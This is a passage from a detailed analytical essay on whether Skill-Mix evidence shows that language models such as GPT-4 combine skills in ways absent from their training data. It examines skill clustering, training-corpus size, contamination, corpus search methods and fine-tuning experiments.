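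f × (p/f)^k = p^k × (1/f)^(k − 1).

The first factor on the right is the published estimate, so the true expected count is (1/f)^(k − 1) times that estimate. If f is 0.1, the multiplier is 10,000 for five skills and 100,000 for six. The average five-skill combination would then appear in about 680 training passages rather than 0.068, and the average six-skill combination in about 98. If the topics also appeared only in that tenth of the corpus, both figures would be another ten times higher.

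Much weaker clustering would still invalidate the published conclusion that more than a third of GPT-4's successes were on unseen combinations. The table gives the value of f below which the conclusion fails, for the published inputs and for the earlier corrections to passage length and skill frequency.

| Inputs | Five skills: fails below | Six skills: fails below |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.96 | 0.45 |
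| Adjusted for longer answers | fails without clustering | 0.83 |
| Likely frequencies instead of upper bounds | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Likely frequencies, adjusted for longer answers | 0.75 | 0.48 |

With the published figures, the five-skill conclusion holds only if the skills cluster very little. A corpus includes code, price lists and website menus as well as prose. If these non-prose passages make up one in twenty of the total and contain none of the skills, f is already 0.95.

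Overlapping definitions could cause a similar problem. For example, a passage with the accident fallacy arguably also shows a statistical syllogism. If the fallacy is half as common as the average skill, and both skills remained on the list after the group removed the common ones, this one overlap would raise the average expected count for five skills by about 10%, more than half of the 17% that the safety margin allows.

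In this model, each pair of skills appears 1/f times as often as independence predicts. The five-skill conclusion therefore fails if pairs appear about 4% more often than independence predicts, and the six-skill conclusion fails if they appear about 2.2 times as often as it predicts. An average pair should appear in about two of every 10,000 passages. A researcher would need to find one pair about 2,400 times, in more than 11 million passages, for a 4% excess to differ from chance by two standard errors. Detecting a 2.2-fold excess would take tens of thousands of passages.

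Combining the results for all 3,486 pairs of the 84 remaining skills would be far more efficient. It could reveal an average excess of 4% with several thousand passages, but only if someone checked each passage for every skill. We don't know how large the group's check was, so we can't say whether it could have detected even the larger excess.

Under this model, there is probably a limit to how strongly the skills can cluster. At the published frequency, the average passage shows about 1.2 of the 84 skills. If all the skills appeared in only a tenth of the corpus, the average passage there would show 12 skills in three sentences, which is hard to believe. If they appeared in 45% of it (f = 0.45), the average would be 2.7, which seems possible for a passage of argument. So the 100,000-fold error is an extreme case, but weaker clustering could plausibly invalidate the published six-skill conclusion.

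### Evidence that skills cluster

No one appears to have published figures on how often Skill-Mix's skills occur together in a training corpus. The closest evidence comes from research on words, persuasion and web pages.

Individual words are far from independent. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church (2000) studied how often news stories repeat a word. The name "Noriega" appeared in about 0.6% of stories. If mentions were independent, about 0.004% of stories would mention it twice, but about 0.45% did, 125 times as many. Church also split each story in half and counted the halves that contained "hostages". In one year of Associated Press reports, about 17 stories would have the word in both halves if the halves were independent, but 638 did.

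Words with little content of their own cluster less. The word "except" was about three times as likely to appear in the second half of a story if it had appeared in the first, whereas "Kennedy", which was about as common overall, was more than 20 times as likely. Devices such as modus ponens can appear in text on any subject, so they may cluster more like "except" than "Kennedy". But a threefold excess among pairs of skills would still correspond to an f of about a third, which is too low to support either published conclusion.

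Repeating a word is different from using two different skills, and news stories are longer than three-sentence passages. But Church also found that words absent from the first half of a story, but present in similar stories, were more likely than other words to appear in the second half, though the effect was weaker than for repeated words. Church attributes some of the uneven word use to genre. For example, "said" is common in journalism and fiction but may not appear at all in scholarly writing.

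Persuasive devices also depend on genre. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) uses automatic classifiers to compare two collections of articles. The propagandist articles tended to use more persuasion techniques, and the classifiers labelled more than 90% of them as opinion or satire. Knowing a passage's genre therefore gives some information about many devices at once, as the model of a skill-rich fraction assumes.

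Some devices also appear together because one strengthens the other. For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) had experts mark 18 techniques in 451 articles. They note that writers who cast doubt on someone often reinforce the message with name-calling or emotionally loaded language.

However, even this corpus is too small to test rare pairs. Its 21,230 sentences contain 48 red herrings and 15 straw men (misrepresentations of an opponent's view that are easier to refute). If the two were independent, the chance of finding at least one sentence with both would be about 3%. Annotating the corpus took 395 hours.

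Clustering appears weaker within a single genre. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) marked 25 techniques in parliamentary debates and social media posts. The Bulgarian debates have about 0.66 marked stretches of text per sentence and the Polish debates about 0.68. If these were scattered at random, about 48% of Bulgarian sentences and 49% of Polish ones would contain at least one. The actual figures are 50% and 46%, so the techniques don't seem to cluster in a few sentences. This check is rough because a marked stretch can cover several sentences and a sentence can contain the same technique twice.

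The corpus gives less support to the assumption that skills are independent of topics. Piskorski and colleagues found more appeals to values in documents about abortion and demographics, and more appeals to fear in documents about hate speech. Among the skills and topics in Skill-Mix, self-serving bias may likewise be more common in writing about triathlons than about knots.

The best evidence for independence comes from a training corpus. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used a classifier to label each web page in a 200-billion-token corpus with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. On a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (one label determines the other), topic and format scored about 0.10. Most individual pairs were close to independent, with understandable exceptions such as documentation paired with software development. Wettig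 and colleagues conclude that treating topic and format as independent is a good approximation.

That may be good enough for choosing training data, but Skill-Mix requires a much closer approximation. With 24 labels of each type, a score of 0.10 could mean that the typical page (by geometric average) belongs to a pair up to 37% more common than independence predicts. The labels describe whole pages rather than devices within a passage, so the 37% figure can't be applied to skills. But it shows that data can look nearly independent on a standard measure and still depart from independence by far more than 4%.

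*MAFALDA* (2023), a set of texts labelled with fallacies, is even less useful here. Most of its fallacies appear with any particular other fallacy less than 30% of the time, which the paper presents as a sign that the definitions are broadly distinct. But these are alternative labels for the same stretch of text, not separate skills in one passage. A rate below 30% also doesn't show independence, because two rare, independent fallacies would appear together far less often than that.

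### Why clustering might leave most combinations unseen

Dependence between skills can also lower the expected count, because some skills appear together less often than chance predicts. An argument by modus ponens may fill most of a three-sentence text, leaving little room for other skills. A writer explaining how a beehive fits together has little reason to add a red herring. Five skills form ten pairs, so if each pair appeared 10% less often than independence predicts, and these effects multiplied, all five skills would appear together about 65% less often. Skill-Mix's designers needed more than seven minutes to combine four random skills on purpose, which suggests that people rarely do so by accident.

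Skills can also cluster in separate families. Imagine 100 skills in ten families of ten, with each family appearing only in its own tenth of the corpus. Each skill is as concentrated as in the earlier example with f at 0.1, but here only 2,520 of the 75 million possible sets of five come from a single family, and the rest never appear. The average expected count falls to about a third of what independence predicts. The average passage shows only 1.4 of the skills, so the text is not implausibly crowded.

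Real text is probably somewhere between these extremes. *Persuasion Index* (2026) scores arguments on 15 features and finds two groups of features whose scores tend to rise and fall together. One group includes evidence, logic and explicit argumentation, and the other consists mostly of emotional and personal appeals. Skill-Mix's ten published skills also fall into groups. They come from six categories, including logic, rhetoric, literature and physical knowledge, and no category has more than three of them, so any five must come from at least two categories. If the full list is similar, most prompts require skills from different categories, and the tendency of skills in the same category to occur together will seldom produce the required combination.

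Even when clustering raises the expected count, it may not raise the number of combinations the corpus covers. The expected count is an average, and a few common combinations can account for most of it. Suppose 2,000 passages each show one of 1,000 possible combinations, so the expected count is 2.

| How the passages are distributed | Combinations covered | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Two for every combination | 1,000 | 0 |
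| At random, with all combinations equally likely | about 865 | about 135 |
| 1,800 on 50 popular combinations, 200 at random on the rest | about 230 | about 770 |

If a model succeeds on 400 of the combinations, at least 170 of those must be unseen in the last case. But the test that Yu and colleagues use would give no evidence of novelty in any of the three cases, because it compares the success rate of 0.4 with the expected count of 2. The test is conservative because it counts every passage as if it could cover a new combination, and it becomes more conservative the more unevenly people combine skills.

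Many web pages share the same combination of characteristics. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web documents, labels each document in 12 categories, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. The main labels occur in only 14.1 million different combinations, an average of about 1,700 documents per combination. This is partly because the categories include both broad and narrow subjects, and a page about algebra must also be about mathematics. If people combine skills this unevenly, a corpus could contain billions of passages with five listed skills and still lack most possible sets of five.

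If clustering makes the estimate fail, GPT-4's novelty is unproven but not refuted. The corpus might cover enough skill combinations to account for all of GPT-4's successes, or for only a small share of them.

### A measurement that would settle the matter

Researchers could replace the independence assumption with a measurement, without testing each of the 31 million possible sets of five skills. They would only need to count how many of the 84 skills each passage shows, which determines how many sets of five or six it contains. Averaging the number of sets of a given size over many passages, then dividing by the number of possible sets of that size, estimates how often a set appears on average, even if some skills tend to occur together or apart.

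At the published success rates and topic frequency, the five-skill conclusion fails if passages show an average of at least 0.022 sets of five skills each. The six-skill conclusion fails if they average at least 0.20 sets of six. The table shows how many skill-rich passages would produce these averages if all other passages showed too few skills to form a set.

| Listed skills in each skill-rich passage | Share of passages needed to defeat the five-skill conclusion | The same, for six skills |
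|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | impossible |
| 6 | 0.37% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.11% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.009% | 0.09% |

The conclusion about six skills therefore holds if passages with seven or more of these skills are very rare. This seems likely for three-sentence passages, but the sample should use five-sentence passages, because six-skill answers can be up to five sentences long. The passages should also be about the test's topics, so that the count reflects any link between topics and skills.

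Checking 10,000 passages for all 84 skills would take 840,000 judgements. That is within reach, since the published estimate used more than 250,000. A larger study could train a small model to imitate a large one's judgements. *Essential-Web v1.0* used this method to label its whole collection, which took about 90,000 hours of processor time.

Grading errors would be the main difficulty. A grader that wrongly found each skill in 1% of passages would add an average of 0.84 false skills per passage. It might also read some passages generously and find several doubtful skills in them, which would look like clustering. Human experts tend to miss skills instead, which would make combinations look rarer than they are. Da San Martino and colleagues found that their annotators disagreed mainly because one of them had missed an instance. A reliable study would need people to recheck the passages with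 the most skills, because those passages largely determine the result.

If the average were below the limit for six skills, the published conclusion would hold without the independence assumption, at least for the corpus the researchers sampled. If it were above the limit, they would also need to find out how many different combinations appear in the skill-rich passages, because most combinations could still be unseen if the same sets of skills kept recurring.

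## What the training data cover

Even if skills do occur independently, the estimate is for a different corpus from the one GPT-4 trained on. GPT-4's training data are secret, so Yu and colleagues measured RedPajama instead. GPT-4 probably trained on more text than RedPajama contains, and on other kinds of text.

### How much text the conclusion can bear

The expected count grows in proportion to the number of passages, so a corpus ten times as large makes it ten times as high, other things being equal. This turns the safety margins (1.17 for five skills and 54 for six) into limits on the size of the corpus. RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens. With the other inputs unchanged, the conclusion that more than a third of GPT-4's successes were on unseen combinations fails above about 1.4 trillion tokens for five skills, and above about 65 trillion for six. (Neither these limits nor the calculations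 below that build on them come from the published papers.)

GPT-4's training data almost certainly exceeded the first limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the data at 4.9 trillion datapoints, which for a language model means roughly words or tokens. OpenAI has not published the number, so this must be an estimate, but the five-skill conclusion could hold only if the estimate were more than three times too high.

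Newer models are trained on far more data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens for its largest model, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick, whereas Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for both. The table shows the success rate a model would need to support the same conclusion, based on the published frequencies.

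| Training data | Tokens (trillions) | Success rate needed, k = 5 | Success rate needed, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 1.2 | .10 | .0015 |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's figure) | 4.9 | .42 | .006 |
| Trinity Large | 17 | impossible | .021 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | impossible | .040 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | impossible | .049 |

If the training corpus has more than about 12 trillion tokens, even a perfect score on five skills would not pass the test. With six skills, a score as high as GPT-4's (.08) would still pass for every corpus in the table.

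These sizes are only roughly comparable because models split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) puts one model's corpus at 12.5 trillion tokens by that model's own method, and estimates that other models' methods would give more than 15 trillion. Developers may also train on the same text more than once. This raises the token total without adding new combinations, so the total can overstate how much distinct text a model was trained on.

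### What one more skill is worth

A harder test can make up for a larger corpus. At the published frequency, adding a skill makes the expected count about 69 times smaller, so it offsets about 69 times more data. Rearranging the novelty test gives the number of skills required:

k > log(1.5 × topic frequency × number of passages ÷ success rate) ÷ log(1 ÷ skill frequency).

A corpus of 33 trillion tokens has about 1.4 trillion passages if its sentences are as long as RedPajama's. For a model with a success rate of .08, the formula gives a minimum of 5.8 skills, so six are enough. At a success rate of .01, the minimum would be 6.3, so the test would need seven. The formula must use the model's success rate for the number of skills being tested. That rate falls as skills are added, so an evaluator can't simply add skills until the argument works.

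Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year. At that pace, one extra skill would offset a little over three years of growth. The pace may have slowed, since Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek used in 2026. However, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, which is enough raw text to pass the six-skill limit of 65 trillion tokens.

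The factor of 69 also assumes that passages stay the same length, but Skill-Mix allows one more sentence for each extra skill. If each skill becomes more common in proportion to passage length, going from five skills to six makes up for only about a 14-fold increase in training data, and going from six to seven makes up for about a 12-fold increase. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping the limit at three sentences, which would make the task harder.

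Correcting for both the longer answers and the size of the corpus puts the six-skill result in doubt too. The next table gives the largest corpus for which the published conclusion holds after the earlier corrections to passage length, skill frequency and success rate.

| Inputs | Limit for five skills (trillion tokens) | Limit for six skills (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.4 | 65 |
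| Adjusted for longer answers | 0.3 | 3 |
| Likely frequencies, adjusted for longer answers | 3.7 | 49 |
| The same, with the lowest plausible success rates | 1.3 | 10 |

If GPT-4 trained on 4.9 trillion tokens, the five-skill conclusion fails in every row. The six-skill conclusion fails only when the published frequencies are adjusted for longer answers. The likely frequencies are probably the better guide, so the six-skill conclusion still looks reasonably safe on corpus size alone. But the larger corpus reduces the published margin from 54 to about 13, which leaves less room for clustering.

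### What a token count leaves out

The kind of text matters even more than the amount. If a developer filtered the web for thoughtful, well-argued pages and this doubled the frequency of every skill, the expected count for a combination of six skills would rise 64-fold. Adding billions of tokens of code would instead lower the frequency of skills such as metaphor, which code rarely contains.

Developers disclose much less about what kinds of text they train on than about how much. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases from 17 families of models with public weights. By their criteria, 37 of the releases disclosed the size of the training data, but only three disclosed its breakdown by subject and two its breakdown by language. None adequately reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model. Disclosure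 is also not steadily improving. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, scores fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave their proportions, which made an imitation like RedPajama possible. Meta's later reports contain no equivalent list.

After pre-training, developers usually also train a chatbot on examples of instructions and good answers. These examples make up a tiny share of the training tokens, but requests such as "explain this with a metaphor" are common among them, and a measurement of RedPajama would not include them. Even so, they could not easily cover the test by accident. To match GPT-4's success rate of .12 on the shorter list of skills, they would have to cover about 370 million five-skill combinations, which at 60 tokens each comes to 22 billion tokens of very unusual writing. A developer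 could produce this much on purpose, since it is less than 2% of the size of RedPajama, but nobody would have had a reason to do so for GPT-4.

A developer can train a model to combine skills without covering every combination. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), Kaur, Park, Goyal and Arora had a strong model list the skills that a chatbot needs for following instructions, then write questions and answers that each used a random pair of them. Training on 4,000 of these examples turned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a capable chatbot. A set of that size can cover almost none of the combinations in Skill-Mix, but it trains a model to combine skills on request. This training could partly explain a model's success on unseen combinations, and counting combinations would not reveal its effect.

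The Skill-Mix test has been public since 2023. Yu and colleagues released ten skills and ten topics, which yield 2,520 five-skill combinations, or about one in three million of the combinations possible with the full lists. They also published sample answers and grades, and they keep a public leaderboard. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before the test existed, but newer models may well have trained on this material. Yu and colleagues also warn that a modest number of random prompts would reveal the full lists of skills and topics. About 520 five-skill prompts would be enough on average. Anyone who tests a model on a company's servers sends the company the prompts, and the published test of GPT-4 used 500 combinations. Yu and colleagues' preliminary results suggested that training on answers to such prompts improves scores somewhat.

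Long before Skill-Mix existed, the web had many worked examples of fallacies and figures of speech. Wikipedia, textbooks and study guides explain many of the skills on Skill-Mix's list. A page that illustrates one fallacy after another can include several skills in a few sentences without connecting them, but such pages cover few different combinations. A list of 84 skills in alphabetical order, with a one-sentence example of each, contains only 80 runs of five neighbouring skills, and another site with the same list in the same order adds no new combinations. Exercises that ask students to find all the fallacies in a short speech are a more likely source of unusual combinations.

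Text written by other models makes it harder to judge which combinations are new to a model trained after GPT-4. Trinity Large, for example, trained on a mixture of web pages and synthetic data. Rewriting existing pages mostly adds passages with combinations the corpus already had, which raises the expected count but not the coverage. Prompting a model for random mixtures of styles, subjects and tasks can produce combinations that no person has written. A later model may train on this text, so a combination absent from human writing may still be in that model's training data.

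In the original test, Xwin-LM-70B's answers to several questions suggested that its developers had trained it on output from ChatGPT and GPT-4. When Yu and colleagues asked its name, for example, it replied, "My name is ChatGPT". At k = 5, it did better than GPT-3.5-turbo under the ordinary scoring (.08 against .04), but its score fell to .01 when answers got no credit for naming their skills. It had not learned from the stronger models how to show five skills without naming them.

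### Nearly covered combinations

A combination counts as unseen if no training passage contains all of its parts, even if some passages lack only one. Suppose the prompt asks for six skills in a passage about beekeeping. At the published frequencies, RedPajama should contain about 190 passages that show five of the six skills on any topic, or about 28 at the lower, more likely frequencies. So for most six-skill prompts, the corpus probably contains passages a writer could start from.

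As corpora grow, most six-skill prompts remain unseen, but the training data contain closer matches to them. For an average six-skill combination, at the published frequencies, RedPajama should have less than one passage with all six skills on any topic, and less than one with five of them on the right topic. Both figures rise to nearly two for a corpus of 4.9 trillion tokens, and to about 12 and 11 for 33 trillion.

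How much a model must change an existing passage depends on what the passage lacks. A model can often add a red herring by putting an irrelevant question at the end, but to add modus ponens it may have to rebuild the whole passage around an argument. Changing the topic can also be easy or hard. A boast that credits talent for victory and blames the weather for defeat works for a duelist, a triathlete or a gardener with few changes, but a swordplay metaphor may make no sense in a passage about sewing.

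Research on contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, gives some idea of how much near matches help. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies of a question can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic variants. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such material on Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They trained the model further on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, keeping each problem's logical structure but changing its surface details. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on those problems, and by just as much on the other half, which the extra training had left out.

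In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with disguised near-duplicates of test problems, four for each of 125 problems. Accuracy on the other 125 test problems was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training on ordinary examples alone. They call this shallow generalisation because accuracy improved on new problems in the same test but mostly not on related tests. The evidence about related tests is weaker. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one they used for MuSR, so that test might not have revealed an improvement.

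Training on texts that only resembled the test problems had much less effect. Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on the texts in its own training data that were most similar to MuSR problems but did not pose the same task, and its accuracy barely changed. On a set of logic puzzles, even training on disguised duplicates hardly improved accuracy, and training on one heavily altered version lowered it.

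These were reasoning problems with definite answers, so the results may not carry over to writing. If they do, a passage that shares five skills with a prompt will help only if the shared part supplies most of what the prompt requires. A template that needs only a new topic is much closer to the duplicates that raised scores on MuSR. The experiment also suggests that training on thousands of similar writing exercises might raise a model's success rate on new Skill-Mix prompts, even if none of the exercises contained the exact skill combinations in those prompts.

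### Searching for words

Researchers can search an open corpus directly instead of estimating its contents. In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu, Min and colleagues built an index of 5 trillion tokens, including the RedPajama dataset. It can count how often any string of words appears, typically within a fraction of a second. The index is a suffix array, which sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so all copies of a phrase of any length are next to one another. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses an extended version of this index for the OLMo models, which include Olmo 3. Within seconds, it shows which stretches of a model's answer appear word for word in the training data.

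Similar tools can measure what share of a model's word sequences are new. *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) compared the output of GPT-2 and three smaller models with human text that the models had not trained on. The models' text was considerably less novel than the human text in small-scale structure, such as the relation between two words, but as novel or more so in larger structures, such as the shape of a whole sentence. The models also sometimes copied long passages from their training data, a few of them more than 1,000 words long.

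*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) reports a different pattern in the Pythia models, whose training data are public. Sequences of more than four words or word fragments were less often new in the models' text than in human writing, while shorter ones were more often new. Larger models produced fewer new sequences. The two studies used different models and different human texts for comparison, which may explain why they disagree about short sequences. In both studies, models produced plenty of new wording but also reused wording from their training data.

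Neither result provides much evidence about combinations of skills, because a skill has no fixed wording. Someone could quickly search RedPajama for "dance with steel", but no search string would find metaphors in general. A search for "if" and "then" would return millions of sentences that don't use modus ponens and miss some that do, such as "Flinch and you lose; you flinched, so you lost". Self-serving bias is even harder to search for, because recognising it requires knowing who is speaking and what they did.

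Tools that allow for small differences in wording only partly solve this. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches corpora of more than a trillion words or fragments for approximate matches. On seven benchmarks, it lists 36 cases of possible contamination that only the approximate search flagged, such as a sentence about the difference between direct and alternating current. The matches cover about ten tokens and are fairly close to the original phrasing. Such a search could miss the similarity between two boasts that use the same four skills, one about dueling and the other about chess, because they might not share three words in a row.

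### Searching for meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for tasks rather than phrases, which is closer to what Skill-Mix needs. They used a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test problem, they took the training examples with the most similar embeddings and had a language model judge whether solving each example would be enough to solve the problem.

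The search found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. It found none for MuSR. It covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pre-training data, so the true numbers could be higher. Filters based on wording would have caught very few of these duplicates. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, which looks for a shared run of 50 characters, would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

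This is a reason to be cautious about treating the absence of matching text as evidence of novelty, but it doesn't show that Skill-Mix's combinations were in the training data. Thousands of people have written a function that flattens a nested list, one of the MBPP tasks, but far fewer have had a reason to combine modus ponens, a red herring and self-serving bias in a few sentences about sewing.

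Embeddings alone would probably not find such a passage either, because they tend to reflect what a text is about. A query about sewing would mostly return other passages about sewing, whatever rhetorical devices they used. Even Spiesberger and colleagues used similarity only as a first filter. Among the closest 0.1% of texts, the share of real duplicates ranged from almost none at the lower similarities to between 60% and 85% at the highest.

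A search for a skill combination could start with the topic and then check the skills one at a time. At the published frequencies, RedPajama has about 110 million passages on a typical topic. A classifier, a model trained to sort texts, could check all of them for the first skill, keep the 1.44% that show it, and check only those for the second. Checking for five skills this way would take about 112 million judgements per combination, nearly all of them for the first skill. Researchers would only need to search for the combinations in GPT-4's successful answers. Its stricter scores probably rest on about five successes at k = 5 and three at k = 6, so eight searches would cover them, with about 900 million judgements in total. A small classifier could manage that many, though it would be a lot for a large model.

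The main weakness would be that the classifier misses skills. In a check against human labels, Spiesberger and colleagues' judge missed about one in six of the MBPP duplicates in which the training example covered only part of the task or a broader version of it. If the classifier missed each skill that often, and its errors were independent, it would recognise all five skills in only about 40% of the passages that had them. A search that found no examples of a combination would then be weak evidence that the corpus lacked it. To reduce these misses, the researchers could lower the threshold in the early rounds and have people read the few hundred passages that remained at the end.

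Even a perfect search of RedPajama would not be a search of GPT-4's own training data. A cleaner test would run Skill-Mix on a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, and then search those data, including the instructions and synthetic examples from the later stages of training, for the skill combinations the model got right. No one appears to have published such a search. It would answer the question directly for that model, without estimates of corpus size, skill frequency and clustering, but a weak model might succeed on too few six-skill prompts to make the search worthwhile.

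## What experiments with a known training set show

Researchers who choose the training examples know which combinations a model was trained on, so they don't have to estimate what a secret corpus covers. They can give an existing chatbot extra training on some combinations and test it on others. They can also train a small model from scratch on an artificial task and control all of its training data.

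### Teaching chatbots to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues gave two small chatbots extra training on Skill-Mix's skills. They divided the 101 skills by category, to keep closely related skills in the same group. They used 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and held out 48 skills from logic, reasoning, theory of mind, pragmatics, common sense and physical knowledge. They split the 100 topics at random into two sets of 50.

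GPT-4 wrote and graded the training texts, and the group kept only those that earned full marks. This left 4,077 texts with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The texts with two or three skills used only the training half of the list. The one-skill texts used the whole list, to make sure that the chatbots could use each held-out skill on its own. The group did not assign held-out topics to any of the texts.

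The two chatbots were Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, with 13 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with 7 billion. The group fine-tuned them (trained them further) on different portions of the texts, then tested them on up to five skills. As in the original test, the best of three attempts counted, and an answer got no credit for a skill it mentioned by name. The table gives the success rates on held-out skills and topics.

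| Model and fine-tuning texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, before fine-tuning | .28 | .04 | .01 | .00 |
| One skill | .43 | .05 | .01 | .00 |
| One or two skills | .75 | .25 | .05 | .02 |
| One, two or three skills | .78 | .37 | .09 | .02 |
| Mistral-7B, before fine-tuning | .48 | .08 | .01 | .01 |
| One skill | .64 | .20 | .05 | .04 |
| One or two skills | .85 | .37 | .17 | .10 |
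| One, two or three skills | .86 | .49 | .26 | .13 |

Both models became far better at combining three held-out skills, although GPT-4 was never asked to combine any two of those skills in the fine-tuning texts. They also became better at combining four skills, although no text was written to show more than three. This second result goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only sets of skills no larger than those in the training passages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills, rather than particular combinations.

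The one-skill rows are a control for the possibility that a chatbot does badly simply because it doesn't know a skill, such as the statistical syllogism. Fine-tuning on one-skill texts nearly doubled LLaMA-2's success rate on single held-out skills, from .46 to .87, but hardly changed its rate on sets of three. Mistral gained more from these texts, but most of its improvement on sets of three still came from texts that combined skills.

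The next table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning on all the texts, for the training half of the skills and for the whole list.

| Model and skills tested | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, training skills | .17 → .51 | .02 → .24 | .00 → .08 | .00 → .03 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, all skills | .24 → .65 | .02 → .33 | .01 → .15 | .00 → .06 |
| Mistral-7B, training skills | .18 → .66 | .05 → .34 | .01 → .18 | .00 → .05 |
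| Mistral-7B, all skills | .35 → .85 | .06 → .54 | .00 → .19 | .00 → .04 |

Oddly, both models did worse on the skills they had practised combining than on the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that literary and rhetorical skills may be harder to combine, or that the models' original training had prepared them better for the held-out skills. The results for the whole list are also impressive because many of those prompts combine a literary skill with a logical one, which the fine-tuning texts were not designed to do.

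LLaMA-2 also learned more from texts with more skills. Its success rate at combining four skills from the whole list was .11 after training on a random 8,000 of the texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills, and .01 after training on all 10,354 texts with one or two skills.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the tests, so it might have favoured models that had learned to write like it. But LLaMA-2's scores improved similarly when Claude 3 Opus graded its answers. On tests combining three skills from the whole list, they rose from .07 to .57.

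### What fine-tuning leaves open

The models can't have copied these answers from the fine-tuning texts. There are 864,800 combinations of three held-out skills and a held-out topic, and none of the fine-tuning texts were about a held-out topic. Some texts probably showed a held-out skill by accident, because the group checked only for the skills it had asked for. A passage about almost anything can include a familiar fact about physics, for example. But these accidental examples could hardly explain improvements this large.

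Neither Meta nor Mistral has released the data used in the models' original training, or pre-training. Applied to the 2 trillion tokens that Meta reported for LLaMA-2, the formula from the GPT-4 estimate gives about 550 appearances for the average combination of three skills and a topic, or about 100 at the lower, more likely frequencies. (This calculation is not in the paper.) So the largest improvements were on combinations that had probably appeared in the pre-training data. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use an ability they already had.

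Sets of five skills are a better test, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that coverage for them is only 11% when the common skills are excluded. With those skills excluded, the fine-tuned models scored only .02 and .03 with held-out skills. Adding about 1,000 texts with four skills raised LLaMA-2's score on the training skills to .16 and Mistral's to .23, both above 11%, but the scores with held-out skills were only .05 and .02. Unlike the ability to combine three skills, the ability to combine five did not carry over well to the held-out half.

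The models may also have learned some of the test's conventions, such as how to fit three skills into two sentences. They couldn't have learned this from the one-skill texts, so the control doesn't rule it out. Because of the cost, Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. They also caution that all of these skills are fairly closely related.

### Matching familiar fragments

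Researchers who train a model from scratch know what is in its training data, but they usually have to give up natural language. Much of this work responds to *Faith and Fate*, a sceptical 2023 paper in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on problems with many steps, including multiplication of long numbers and logic puzzles. They drew each problem as a graph of its steps and looked for parts of the graph in the training data. They concluded that models often reach an answer by matching familiar fragments of a calculation, without learning a general method. Models they trained on small problems did well on similar ones but failed on larger ones.

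Fragment matching can still produce correct answers to new problems. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out exactly how far it can go. In their basic task, the input is three symbols and the answer is

f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

The first function turns two symbols into an intermediate result, and the second combines that result with the third symbol. Both functions are random tables, so the only rule to learn is the two-step structure. The model is trained only on the input and the final answer.

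Suppose "red hat" and "blue cup" give the same answer when followed by "Monday" or by "Friday". A learner can infer that the two pairs are interchangeable. If it has also seen the answer for "red hat Sunday", it can answer "blue cup Sunday" without having seen that input. Chang and colleagues treat two fragments as equivalent if they share at least a certain number of contexts in the training data and always give the same answer in those contexts. Fragment matching can answer any input that can be turned into a training example through a chain of such substitutions. An earlier version of the paper called this limit the coverage principle.

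A small GPT-2-type model, trained on a version of the task with 50 symbols, stayed at chance accuracy, about 1 in 50, on inputs outside the limit, however long it trained. Inside the limit, it learned fastest where the training data offered the most evidence that two fragments were equivalent. There were about 61,000 possible inputs made entirely of steps that the model had seen. With 5,000 training examples, every test input of this kind was already inside the limit if one shared context counted as enough evidence, but the model mastered unseen inputs only with about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of the total.

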